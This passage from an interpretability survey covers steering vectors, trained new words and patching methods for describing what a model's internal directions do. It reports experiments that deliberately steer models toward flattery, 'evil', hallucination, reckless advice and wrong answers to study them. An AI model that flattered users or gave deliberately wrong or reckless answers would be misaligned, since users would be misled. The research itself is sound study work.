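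To check a description, the researchers gave it to an image generator and measured whether the resulting pictures activated the feature more strongly than random photographs did. This resembles a round-trip test, but with pictures instead of model outputs. In the Gemma 3 encoder, a picture made from a steering-based description ranked above a random photograph 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Descriptions based on the five photographs that most activated the feature reached 72.3 or 79.1 percent, depending on how the researchers highlighted the active regions. Steering the model while it looked at those photographs raised these figures to 78.8 and 83.8 percent. Random vectors did much worse, and steering-based descriptions improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

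Steering also avoided confusing what a feature responds to with something that often appears beside it in photographs. If a feature responds to branches, and birds sit on the branches in most of the top photographs, a describer is likely to say "bird". The steered model, which saw no birds, described the branches. It could also describe things that are hard to name with one noun, such as textures, blur that suggests depth, and lines converging into the distance.

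Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added visual concept vectors at the image positions. Gemma often reported seeing the object but almost never reported it as an injected thought. A describer may therefore get more information from a question about the part of the answer that the vector changes, such as the contents of a picture, than from one about the model's inner state.

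### From nouns to styles and states

Nearly all the successes so far involve vectors for things, which have an advantage because they raise the probability of the word that describes them. A vector for formality raises the probability of words like "furthermore" and "regarding" rather than "formal", so the model would have to recognize a pattern across its own sentences and then find a term for it. The vector also changes the report itself. A vector for brevity may produce the answer "No", a vector for flattery may produce praise for the question, and an "evil" vector may make the answer untrustworthy.

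In a few cases, models have come closer to describing a style. Lindsey made a vector from text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 said it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. That is a good hint but not a full description, because a model told to write loudly might use exclamation marks and no capitals. Lindsey also chose this example for display.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested emotional states more systematically by adding vectors for pain, sadness and fear to Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models while they worked on neutral tasks. He also tested the Qwen models with an add-on that another team had trained to stop them from denying that they have feelings. In one set of trials, he left the vector on while the model answered questions about its state. At moderate strength, with the vector about 0.6 times as long as a typical activation, no version named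 pain in more than 1.9 percent of its reports, and 93.6 percent of Llama's reports described no change.

The information was available inside the models. Just before the report began, a linear classifier could tell pain from sadness with at least 98 percent accuracy, and after a little training most versions could name the emotion on every new task. Such training may not extend to unfamiliar vectors, though. When Ferrara trained models on some states and tested them on others, the models named at most 6 percent of the new states. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) reports better results with concepts. Its best model named 71.2 percent of concepts left out of its training, with no false alarms on clean inputs. Researchers can also train a separate model to read activations, so that the steered model doesn't have to report on itself.

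"Pain" may also be the wrong word for Ferrara's vector. On prompts ending in "I feel:", it made Llama use words like "guilty" and "worthless", and no completion mentioned physical pain. A model that answered "self-contempt" might have described the effect better than the label does. But a wrong label wouldn't explain why the models so often said that nothing had changed.

### Why stronger steering garbles the report

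If a model doesn't notice a vector, the obvious remedy is to increase the strength. This soon stops working, because the vector acts on the same activations that the model needs to understand the question and write an answer. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it, so a long vector crowds out everything else. If the vector is ρ times as long as the activation h and at right angles to it, the share of h that survives rescaling is

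1 / √(1 + ρ²)

h keeps 98 percent of its former size at ρ = 0.2, 86 percent at ρ = 0.6, and only 55 percent at ρ = 1.5. The question and the instructions are part of h, so they weaken as the vector grows. Later layers can restore some of what is lost, but they also receive the altered activations.

Lindsey saw the result in Opus 4.1. At low strengths, the model usually failed to detect the vector, and at high strengths the concept dominated its output. With a strong vector for "vegetables", it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it instead of answering the question. The range of useful strengths can be narrow. In Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' tests, Gemma usually failed to detect vectors 0.1 times as long as the activation, and at 0.4 times it reported seeing the concept in the blank image about half the time.

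Some styles may have no useful range of steering strengths. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that many stylistic traits can't be steered reliably without making the output incoherent. Rhyme, screenplay format and the style of a tweet were among the hardest to steer in both models tested. If a vector has a clear effect only at strengths that make the output incoherent, the model can't write a sensible report about it.

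Reports from a model overwhelmed by steering are hard to interpret. With Ferrara's strongest vectors, at ρ = 1.5, Llama now named pain in 37.8 percent of its reports about itself. It also named pain in 38.3 percent of its answers when he kept the vector on and asked it to judge the mood of a neutral passage by someone else. The vector affected both kinds of answer about equally, so the reports about itself carried no extra information. Fear was a partial exception. Qwen2.5-7B named it in 37.2 percent of reports about itself and in 7.5 percent of judgments about the passage.

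Ferrara also showed an unsteered model the answers written under these strong vectors, as if someone else had written them. It recognized fear in 62 to 78 percent of the fear-steered answers and pain in 15 to 79 percent of the pain-steered ones, depending on which version had written them. The 79 percent was for answers from the smaller Qwen model with the add-on, which had named pain in only 2.2 percent of its own reports.

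## Can a model define a new word trained to carry a behavior?

Nothing in the prompt stands for a steering vector, so researchers have to ask the model about "injected thoughts" or unusual states. A neologism (new word) is easier for the model to talk about. Hewitt and colleagues train a new token until it causes a behavior, then ask the model what the word means.

### Training the word

The study covers seven simple behaviors in Gemma-3-4B-IT, including flattery, refusals and one-sentence answers. For each behavior, the researchers took 700 questions from LIMA, a collection of varied user requests, and had a stronger model answer each one three times under a plain instruction such as "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible." They then removed the instruction from the resulting 2,100 examples and ended each question with "Give me a ~flattery answer", where "~flattery" is the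 new token. Gemma receives the token's embedding, not its spelling, so the name can't reveal the meaning.

The embedding starts as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding, "accurate" for the three behaviors that concern length and "single" for the other four. Training changes only this embedding. Each example pairs a wanted answer, which shows the behavior, with the model's default answer to the same question. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method with Mistral 7B and used a loss that can be written as

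rise(y) = log p(y) now − log p(y) before training

loss = −log σ(β[rise(wanted) − rise(default)]) − log σ(β · rise(wanted))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and β is a constant, 0.2 in their experiments. The first part of the loss widens the gap between the two answers. Training could achieve that by making both less likely, so the second part pushes the wanted answer to become more likely in its own right. When Hewitt and colleagues trained on the wanted answers alone, with an ordinary likelihood loss, their words closed 70 percent of the gap to the training examples on average, compared with 92 percent for the paired loss.

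### How a word differs from a steering vector

The trained embedding enters the model before the first layer, at one position in the prompt, and influences later tokens through attention, as any other word does. A steering vector usually enters at a middle layer, so it bypasses the early layers that process ordinary words, and it acts on every generated token. A model that can define its trained words might therefore still be unable to define a vector added at a middle layer.

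Training can also find only effects that a single input embedding can produce, and some steering effects may not be among them. To use the method on an existing vector, someone has to generate answers with the vector and then train a word on those answers, as *We're Talking Past Our Models* does for an "evil" vector.

Even a trained token may not work fully like a word. On five of the behaviors, tokens trained in a single sentence closed 101 percent of the gap in that sentence, but an average of 75 percent across several phrasings. Training with ten phrasings and six negated ones ("Give me a not ~flattery answer") raised that average to 96 percent. A token that works only in one sentence is closer to a switch than a word, so there is less reason to expect a model to be able to define it.

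### The questionnaire and the plug-in evaluation

To get a full description, Hewitt and colleagues ask Gemma twelve questions, made up of four requests in three versions each. The requests are to list five synonyms for the word, describe what such responses are like, describe the sentiment of the coming answer, and write an instruction that would cause the behavior. One version gives no reason, one adds "I am trying to understand your behavior", and one adds that the user wants to understand Gemma as a language model. Every prompt ends by requesting a ~flattery answer, and the researchers write the first few words of the reply so that Gemma doesn't ignore the question.

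Gemma also answers nearly the same questions without the new word. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, reads both sets of answers and condenses them into one instruction, which the paper calls the long verbalization.

The plug-in evaluation then replaces the new word in the prompt with the verbalization, or with a single synonym, as in "Give me a lengthy answer", and checks whether that text produces the behavior the word was trained to carry. The table shows what percentage of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each text closed on 100 new questions.

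| Behavior | New word | Long verbalization | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | −1 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 36 | 58 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 | 86 |
| Frequent "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 23 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 | 39 |

The verbalization for long answers worked as well as the new word, even though its row looks like a failure. Gemma's answers grew from 778 words to 1,046 with the new word and 1,061 with the verbalization, while the training examples averaged 1,512. Dividing each verbalization's effect by the effect of its word, as in the round-trip formula for vectors, gives an average of about 91 percent for the seven verbalizations. Only those for refusal (80 percent) and "like" (31 percent) had clearly less effect than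 their words.

Gemma didn't write the instructions that the researchers tested, so the score may not reflect Gemma's own ability. If it does, it is remarkable for a model with four billion parameters.

### Reading the behavior off the answers

Gemini wrote the summaries after reading answers that Gemma had produced with the new word in the prompt. Those answers tend to show the behavior whether or not they describe it, so Gemini could have based its summaries entirely on how Gemma wrote, without using any of Gemma's statements about the word.

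The "like" word is the clearest example. When asked what ~like responses are, Gemma described a focus on individual elements, short simple thoughts and a single beam of light. None of its twelve answers mentions that the word "like" is frequent, but several use it repeatedly ("Okay, so, like, I'm trying to explain"). Gemini's instruction begins with a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone" and only later recommends "informal fillers like 'like'". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up the fillers from Gemma's habits. If so, Gemma's account contributed little or nothing to the 32 percent, which would fit the 1 to 5 percent that its synonyms achieved.

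Gemma may also be unusually bad at following this request. When its prompt contained ten examples of the behavior instead of a trained word, it closed 13 percent of the gap for "like", while Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 140 percent. The study doesn't report how Gemma responds to the plain instruction to use "like" as much as possible, so a more accurate description might have worked only slightly better.

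The flattery word has a perfect verbalization score and a similar problem. Asked to describe ~flattery responses, Gemma called them "almost robotic" and overly formal in one answer and clever and playful in two others, while telling the user how brilliant and insightful they were. Gemini's summary correctly opens with an instruction to compliment the user's intelligence, but Gemini could easily have inferred that from the compliments. The words' names don't seem to have given the behaviors away. Gemini's summary for the refusal word mentions a "'neologism' placeholder", so the researchers had probably hidden the names from it.

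Gemma itself defined the word trained to produce one-sentence responses. It described them as "complete, self-contained sentences expressed in exactly one sentence", which anyone could follow without seeing an example. It also wrongly claimed that the responses have to be exact quotations.

The word for wrong answers raises an odder problem, because a model under its influence may also answer questions about the word wrongly. In one accurate answer, Gemma said that the responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". But when the researchers asked for an instruction that would cause the behavior, Gemma gave three proposals that worked better as examples of wrong answers than as descriptions of them. One was to reply with a random word from a list that included "banana" and "bicycle", another was a guide to building a self-aware AI from household materials, and the third was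 a philosophical chatbot named Zenith.

Gemini used the random words, and the resulting instruction closed 127 percent of the gap. On a scale of 1 to 10 for wrongness, a judge gave answers under this instruction 9.3, compared with 7.8 under the trained word. A random word such as "banana" is a wrong answer to most questions, but the training examples came from an instruction to be factually wrong or fatally flawed, which is closer to a confident false statement. The high score therefore doesn't show that the description has shifted toward a different behavior, though comparing the answers themselves probably would.

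### Taking the summarizer out

A control for this problem would run the same description and summary without the trained word. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) includes such a control for models that detect objects in images. It trains a soft prompt, which is a sequence of embeddings that correspond to no real words, then has the model describe the objects and summarizes the descriptions into a text prompt. On a standard accuracy measure, the soft prompt scored 14.7, the text prompt scored 12.5, and a text prompt produced by the same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2. Nearly all of the text prompt's score therefore came from the procedure. For Gemma's seven words, a comparable control would give Gemini ordinary answers written with the word, with no questions about its meaning.

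Another solution is to use training data in which no reader can see the behavior. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, told Qwen2.5-7B in its prompt to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a soft prompt of 128 embeddings to make those numbers more probable. Finally, they replaced the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) with the soft prompt and asked the same model to repeat its system prompt.

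The answers were unreliable, and often the model just wrote that it was a helpful assistant. The researchers therefore built the text sentence by sentence:

1. Sample 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best drafts.
2. Use each extended draft as a real system prompt and measure how well it predicts 256 of the number sequences.
3. Keep the four best and repeat, for up to twelve rounds.

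Eighteen of the 20 texts produced this way named the right animal. When used as prompts, the texts made the model name that animal as its favorite 88 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the original prompt and 4 percent for no prompt. GPT-5.4-mini, an outside model that saw examples of the number sequences and the scores of earlier attempts, never named the animal in 20 runs, so the information here came from the model that held the soft prompt.

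This is better evidence for self-verbalization than Gemma's questionnaire, but the case was favorable. Every preference began as a short written prompt, so a good description existed. A soft prompt of 128 embeddings can also hold far more information than one word. The careful search wasn't essential, because sampling many complete answers and keeping the one that best predicted the numbers also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs.

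Descriptions lose more when the targets are more complicated. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B to turn soft prompts into text, using soft prompts whose tasks were known. Their tasks included judging whether an explanation of what a pronoun refers to is plausible. When the translations were used as prompts, they kept an average of 32 percent of the soft prompts' performance. The translator learned from only 539 general tasks, so the loss may be due more to the amount of training than to the tasks.

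### Synonyms and the starting word

The single-synonym test didn't involve the summarizer, since Hewitt and colleagues inserted Gemma's own words directly. The synonyms did much worse, and many of them seem to describe the word from which training started. For the "like" word, which started as "single", Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". For the wrong-answer word, which also started as "single", it gave "small", "tiny" and "little". For the short-answer word, which started as "accurate", it gave "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Once, it introduced a one-sentence reply as the requested example of an "accurate" answer.

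A similar echo occurred in the object-detection study, where a model that was simply asked about its soft prompt usually reported the blank space that training had started from. A describer can check for this by training the same behavior from two different starting words and keeping only the synonyms that both runs produce.

The synonyms' scores need a baseline too. The prompt "Give me a corresponding answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 787 words to 569, which closes 31 percent of the gap for short answers, almost as much as the 36 percent for "exact". "Corresponding" has no obvious connection with brevity, so perhaps asking for almost any kind of answer makes Gemma write less. Testing randomly chosen adjectives in the same sentence would show how much of each synonym's effect comes from its meaning.

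Park and colleagues got more sensible lists from Mistral 7B, starting from the word "general". The model listed "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct" for short answers, and "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple" for answers suited to children. It also produced the made-up words "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily", which the researchers suspect were attempts to write the new token itself, since they had not blocked it. They didn't test any of the synonyms as prompts, but they did test the original plain-English instructions. These closed 95 percent of the gap for short answers, about the same as the trained word's 96 percent, and 86 percent for children's answers, compared with 69 percent for the trained word.

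### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma about a new word they had trained to produce one-sentence answers. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed synonyms including "no", "lack", "absence", "zero" and "void". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that the team first took this for a negative result, but then tried "lack" and found that it makes models answer briefly.

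When asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", Gemma named three ingredients and ended with "Repeat." Across the test questions, "lack" moved Gemma's average answer length 65 percent of the way to the length of the training examples. The word also shortened answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never encountered the trained token. The rest of the sentence can't fully explain the effect, because "Give me a record answer" left Gemma's average length almost unchanged.

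Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. People find these words odd or unrelated, but they reliably cause the behavior in a model. Other examples have weaker effects. For example, "unrivaled" raised the flattery score from 1.6 to 3.3 out of 10, while the trained word reached 8.7.

The word "lack" may not be meaningless to people. A one-sentence answer lacks nearly everything that Gemma normally includes, such as headings, lists and closing offers of help, and a person told this would find the word less strange. The effect might also come from a resemblance to "laconic". The researchers doubted this at first because the two words share no tokens. However, according to an online summary of the conference version by Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-5 also shortened its answers, from 29 sentences to 5.5, and sometimes mentioned "laconic". If models are reading "lack" as a misspelling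 of "laconic", it is an ordinary synonym for "brief".

The blog post also claims that "lack" describes the trained word better than "single-sentence" does, because an explicit request for one sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone. That may well be true of the tone, but "lack" was a poor match by sentence count, with 15.8 sentences compared with 1.9 for the trained word and 7.0 for the ordinary synonym "statement". The example suggests that the trained word affected terseness as well as length, which a person could add to the description in plain English.

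### Larger models

A stronger model doesn't necessarily give a better definition. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained words for undesirable behaviors in three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, as part of a method for keeping such behaviors away from users. The training included direct questions about each word, such as which of two answers showed more of the behavior it named. They then asked each model 90 times for a one-word definition of the word for reckless advice about extreme sports.

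Qwen3.6-27B most often answered "imbalance" (24 times), but also gave "risky", "careless" and "negligence" a few times each. Gemma-4-31B answered "understand", "lied" and "succeed". OLMo-3.1-32B answered "entity" and "object", which fits the starting word, "thing". Yet all three models could use the word to judge whether an answer contained the behavior, or which of two answers contained more of it, with at least 93 percent accuracy.

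People, too, can often apply a word they can't define. A model that fails to define a word may still have learned something about the target. Its sorting ability could also help, because the model can pick out the outputs that show the behavior for someone else to describe.

The most frequent answer, "imbalance", was also not the most useful. "Careless" appeared only three times in 90, but the prompt "Give a careless answer" raised the original Qwen model's danger score to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing every candidate as a prompt, instead of taking a vote, would have found "careless".

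These results are not closely comparable with those for the seven Gemma words. Before any further fine-tuning, the new word on its own had little effect on Qwen's preference for reckless answers and none on Gemma's, whereas a plain English prompt had a large effect. These tokens mainly named a behavior and hardly caused it, so the models had less to describe. A word can also cause a behavior without working as a name for it. In a pilot with two smaller Qwen models, Africa and Holmes trained words only inside "Give me a … answer", the form that Hewitt and colleagues used, and the words failed as names in 11 of 12 cases. How a word is trained seems to affect whether the model can talk about it.

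### A target that is easy to state and hard to follow

All of these behaviors have short descriptions in English. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* leaves open whether models can describe targets less closely tied to words. The neologism study contains one candidate, an answer that is more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. Its average log-probability per byte must be at least 0.03 higher than the reference's.

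Hewitt and colleagues jointly trained words for this target, for short answers, and for answers with more numbers. They compared using these words with putting five examples in the prompt. The table shows how often the answers were short and how often they met the probability criterion.

| Request | Short (% of answers) | More probable under Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples of "likely" | 47.3 | 28.1 |
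| New word for "likely" | 62.8 | 66.7 |
| New word for "short" | 73.6 | 72.2 |
| New word for "numerical" | 4.7 | 10.2 |
| New words for "numerical" and "likely" | 3.9 | 24.4 |

The trained word clearly beat the examples. But the word for "short" produced probable answers even more often than the word for "likely", which suggests that much of the success came from brevity. Brevity wasn't the only cause, since adding "likely" to "numerical" raised the success rate from 10.2 to 24.4 percent without shortening the answers.

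A person can state this target in one sentence, but Gemma can't look up the probabilities that another model would assign to its answer, so an accurate statement might have almost no effect. The study doesn't test such a statement, because its baseline consists of examples. Its appendix gives verbalizations for the seven simple behaviors but none for this word, so it isn't known whether Gemma could say anything useful about it.

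A good verbalization might not mention Gemini. The exact criterion determines which answers count but doesn't show the model how to write them, whereas the model can follow the instruction "answer briefly and in the most predictable wording". A reader of that instruction wouldn't learn why the training examples were chosen, but could predict fairly well how the answers would change.

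## What if the description disagrees with the vector's label?

When a model is asked to define a new word trained on a vector's outputs, its description can disagree with the vector's label. *We're Talking Past Our Models*, a 2026 study posted on the online forum LessWrong, made vectors labeled "evil", "sycophancy" and "hallucination" and trained a new word on the answers each one produced. The model described the "evil" word as existential dread, the "sycophancy" word as warmth and the "hallucination" word as mysticism.

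### From an "evil" vector to a word for dread

The researchers worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the persona-vector recipe, a difference of means for character traits. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) describes the same recipe for altruism in a Qwen model of that size. Sun and Zhang write a short description of the trait, five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and apply each prompt to 50 questions. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. They keep a pair of answers only if the encouraged one scores at least 50 and the discouraged one scores below 50. They then average the activations over each answer and subtract the discouraged average from the encouraged one.

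The filter checks only for the trait. If the model's evil answers are also gloomy and theatrical, those qualities go into the vector too, as brevity did in the German example.

With the "evil" vector added, the model's answers scored an average of 92.89 out of 100 for evil. When the steered model was asked to explain itself, its replies sounded evil but were partly incoherent. So the researchers trained two new words, one on the original answers written under evil prompts and one on answers written under the vector. The first word produced an ordinary "evil" description. For the second, a language model condensed many of the replies into one instruction, which was mainly about a masochistic kind of dread and only partly about evil.

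### Why projection and trait score can disagree

To check whether the vector really had something to do with dread, the researchers used projection, which measures how far an activation h points along the vector v:

projection = (h · v) / |v|

The dot product h · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |v| is the vector's length. The researchers gave each finished answer to the unsteered model, averaged the model's activations at layer 20 and projected the average onto the vector. Steering must be off for this step because adding αv raises the projection by α|v| regardless of the text.

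Steered answers projected much higher onto the vector than normal answers, as expected. Answers written with the dread word projected more than two standard deviations higher still and scored 80.21 for evil. The researchers then removed both the vector and the word and prompted the model to be dreadful but not evil. When asked how to become powerful, the model wrote that the pursuit of power was "a grim mirage" in an uncaring cosmos. These answers projected about as strongly as the steered ones but scored only 18.71 for evil.

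An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose evil and dread are two directions at right angles, and the vector contains one unit of each, so its length is √2. A steered answer with 2 units of evil and 2 of dread has a projection onto the vector of (2 + 2)/√2 ≈ 2.8. An answer with 4 units of dread and no evil has the same projection. A judge asked only about evil would score the first answer much higher.

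The directions for evil and dread may not be at right angles in the model's activations. If they overlap, text that conveys dread will have a positive projection even onto a vector that contains only evil. Projecting onto v also discards everything at right angles to it, which is nearly everything about the text in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The trait score also has weaknesses. A prompt asking for warmth without sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 89.13 to 55.37, a much smaller fall than for evil. Either the model couldn't fully separate warmth from sycophancy, or the judge counted some of the warmth as sycophancy. For hallucination, the corresponding prompt didn't lower the score much. The mystical answers tended to correct a false claim and then play along with it, for example by noting that John F. Kennedy never met aliens and then imagining that he did. The judge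 counted this as hallucination, which is debatable.

Sun and Zhang found a clearer case of a misleading score when they steered Qwen with a "forgiveness" vector in games about money. In a game where the other player had betrayed the model's trust, the judge rated the answers as more forgiving when the vector was stronger, but the model sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and proposed sending around 30 dollars out of 100. "Forgiving" describes how these answers sound, but someone relying on that label would wrongly predict that the model sends more money.

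### Dread, a mixture or a drifting word

The researchers conclude that the "evil" vector is better explained as a dread vector, which leads to evil when the model is free to express it. Their best evidence is that text with little evil in it can project strongly onto the vector. A second prompt, which asked for evil without dread, gives only mild support, because its answers projected slightly less than the dread-filled ones. If the vector were almost entirely dread, we would expect a large difference, unless the model found it hard to write evil answers without any dread.

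A mixture fits these results better because it explains why both kinds of text project strongly and why the steered answers are so evil. The recipe would also be likely to produce one. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which extracts persona vectors for some of the same traits, defines an evil persona as one that puts human torment "above all other goals" and enjoys human pain. A model asked to play such a character will probably write like a stage villain. One commenter on the LessWrong study similarly said that the examples sounded "emo" or dramatic, whereas people who do evil mostly talk like everyone else.

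Some of the drama may come from leaving the model's usual character, whatever the new character is. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for hundreds of characters in three models and found that the characters differed mainly in how far each was from the default helpful assistant. When the researchers pushed Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B far from the assistant, both wrote mystical, poetic prose without being asked to. A persona vector is computed by subtracting fairly normal answers, so it may well include some of this movement away from the assistant.

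That would help explain the dread and the mysticism, though not the warmth. It also can't explain the evil, because Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" prompts move a model about equally far from the assistant, but the "demon" prompts lead to more harmful answers. They didn't test the model used in the LessWrong study, and the Qwen model they did test invented a human life for itself more often than it turned mystical. One could test the idea by removing the assistant direction from the "evil" vector and training a new word on what remains.

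Independent work also links warmth to sycophancy. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influence how sycophantic it is. According to the summary in *The Geometry of Yes*, another LessWrong post, vectors for "loving", "happy" and "calm" are linked to sycophancy, and suppressing positive emotion makes the model less sycophantic but harsher. A commenter on the neologism study cited this work to argue that what researchers call sycophancy is mostly people-pleasing. The trained word's synonyms, which included "smitten" and "head-over-heels", suggest something closer to infatuation. So "warmth" may describe how the model flatters people more specifically than the label does, without contradicting it.

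The vector may also be mostly evil, and the word may have drifted during training, perhaps because a single embedding captures gloomy vocabulary more easily than malice. The word's answers project more strongly than the steered answers, which suggests that the word exaggerates something. Another commenter thought the main lessons were that steering vectors carry a lot of unintended content and that it is hard to train words that a model will describe faithfully. They also asked how strange the answers look in the many dimensions that a single projection leaves out.

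Drift can't be the whole explanation, because the "dreadful but not evil" prompt contains no trained word and still produces a high projection. The word trained on the original answers also shows that the procedure can produce "evil" when the training data supports it. The difference must therefore come from the steered answers or from the effect of training a word on them. To separate these, the researchers computed a second steering vector from the steered answers. It produced answers that were about as evil as the first vector's but less coherent, and they didn't have the unusually high projection of the dread word's answers. Something about training a word on steered text seems to matter, but the researchers have no formal explanation for it.

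The two "evil" words make sense if the one trained on the original answers describes the target and the one trained on the steered answers describes the effect. But the steered answers score 92.89 for evil, so a description of the effect that hardly mentions evil is incomplete. The two new prompts each ruled out one of the traits, so they don't show whether evil would return if the model were asked only for dread. If it did, the researchers' account would look much stronger. If the evil score stayed near 19, the description would have left out the most important part of the effect.

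### What a vector detects and what it causes

All the projection results also share a limitation: they only show which texts resemble the vector. They don't test the natural assumption that adding the vector makes a model produce similar texts.

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found many vectors for which the assumption fails. They tested five concepts, including wealth-seeking and truthfulness, in three models, and computed a separate vector for the output of each attention head. To measure detection, they used the AUC, which is the chance that a random text with the concept projects higher than a random text without it. To measure control, they added the vector at many positive and negative strengths and scored the concept in the model's answers. They call a vector inverted if it detects the concept well but adding it reliably suppresses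 the concept:

inverted effect = (highest average score at negative or zero strength) − (lowest average score at positive or zero strength)

One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97. But across the steering strengths the researchers kept, each increase made the model's multiple-choice answers less wealth-seeking. The inverted effect was 0.5.

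Torop and colleagues found that adding any such vector makes the steered head look as if the concept were present. Later heads that detect the concept move the same way when the vector is ordinary, but when it is inverted they move as if the concept were absent, even before the model writes its first word. When the researchers used this pattern to flag vectors as inverted and reversed their signs, a standard method that steers many heads at once improved in 27 of 30 experiments. They present the pattern as a diagnostic sign and don't claim that it causes the inversion.

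The "evil" vector acts on the output of a whole layer, where inversion seems to be much rarer than in heads. In Gemma 3 12B, 42 of 529 candidate heads had a strong inverted effect (at least 0.3) and 52 had a strong ordinary one. Of 91 candidate layer outputs, none had a strong inverted effect and nine had a strong ordinary one. The "evil" vector makes answers more evil, so it isn't inverted.

Such cases are rare, but they do occur. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A difference-of-means vector for a layer's output separated the two kinds of question perfectly. The researchers hoped that adding the vector would make the model admit when it didn't know something, but the model refused less and invented more. A natural label for this vector would be "unknown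 name", which correctly describes the questions that match it but is useless for predicting the effect of adding it.

The same experiment shows that a strong match doesn't prove what a vector means. A second vector, built from the model's output vocabulary, also separated real from invented things almost perfectly, although it was at about 83 degrees to the first, so two nearly unrelated directions can pass the same detection test. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a study of conflicting instructions in which the direction that best separated the cases raised the behavioral score only from 0.132 to 0.156, while another direction raised it to 0.530.

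Dreadful text projects highly onto the "evil" vector, which is a reason to suspect that the vector causes dread, but the steered answers are better evidence. A judge could score them for dread as well as evil, at several steering strengths, without using projection.

### Testing a true description against the wrong standard

A description that disagrees with the label may score low because it captures a real part of the vector's effect that the label leaves out. For example, suppose the description "dreadful but not evil" is scored on how much evil it reproduces. If the unsteered model scores close to zero, the description closes about 20 percent of the gap to the steered answers. That low score doesn't show that the target is hard to put into words, because the researchers made the original evil answers by prompting for evil and so already had words for it.

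An inverted vector makes the problem worse. In an invented example, a model scores 50 out of 100 for wealth-seeking, its "wealth-seeking" vector lowers the score to 30, and the examples used to make the vector average 90. A describer reads the steered answers and writes "show less interest in money", which lowers the score to 32 when used as a prompt. Measured against the steered answers, the description closes (32 − 50)/(30 − 50), or 90 percent, of the gap. Measured against the examples, it closes (32 − 50)/(90 − 50), or −45 percent, because it accurately describes a vector that moves the model away from them.

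The comparison with steered answers has to come first, because a description can reproduce those answers without reproducing the target. If it does, the vector is mislabeled or badly made, and the result doesn't show whether the target can be described. Testing that requires either a vector that produces the target or a description written from the examples themselves.

The opposite mistake is easier to overlook. A describer who has seen the label or the original examples can write "seek wealth", and the prompt will reproduce the target very well. The description would look successful even though adding the vector has the opposite effect.

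## What does patching a vector into an explanation prompt recover?

A describer who has seen a vector's label can repeat it. One way to prevent this is to give a language model the vector, with no other information about it, and ask what it means. A vector isn't text, so researchers write a prompt with a blank in it and insert the vector into the model's activations at the blank. This patching changes the activations at only one or a few positions, whereas when a steered model reports on itself, the vector acts directly on every word of the answer.

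### Filling in the blank

Suppose someone has a vector for formality but no label for it. They write the prompt

The word X means

where X is a placeholder, and run the model. At an early layer they overwrite the activation at X with the vector, then let the remaining layers run as usual. When the model works out what should follow "means", attention brings in information from the position of X, which now holds the vector. If the model continues with "official or polite", that phrase is a candidate description, and a round-trip test can show whether it works as a prompt.

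*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presented this as a general method for reading activations. The activation can come from any layer and position in one run and go into any layer of another run, even in a different model. The prompt determines what kind of information comes out, such as a single fact for "The capital of X is" or a description for "Tell me facts about X." The output also depends on the source layer. When the researchers took the activation on the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers, the model's explanations were first about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander.

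In the same year, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used prompts such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message". They repeated the placeholder five times and overwrote all five copies at the third layer of a Llama model. They also dealt with a problem that affects any method of this kind, which is that a model keeps writing after it has run out of information. If the answer is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", perhaps only the first two words came from the activation. So they scored each word by how much it depends on the patch:

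relevance = P(word | earlier words, activation in the blank) − P(word | earlier words, no activation in the blank)

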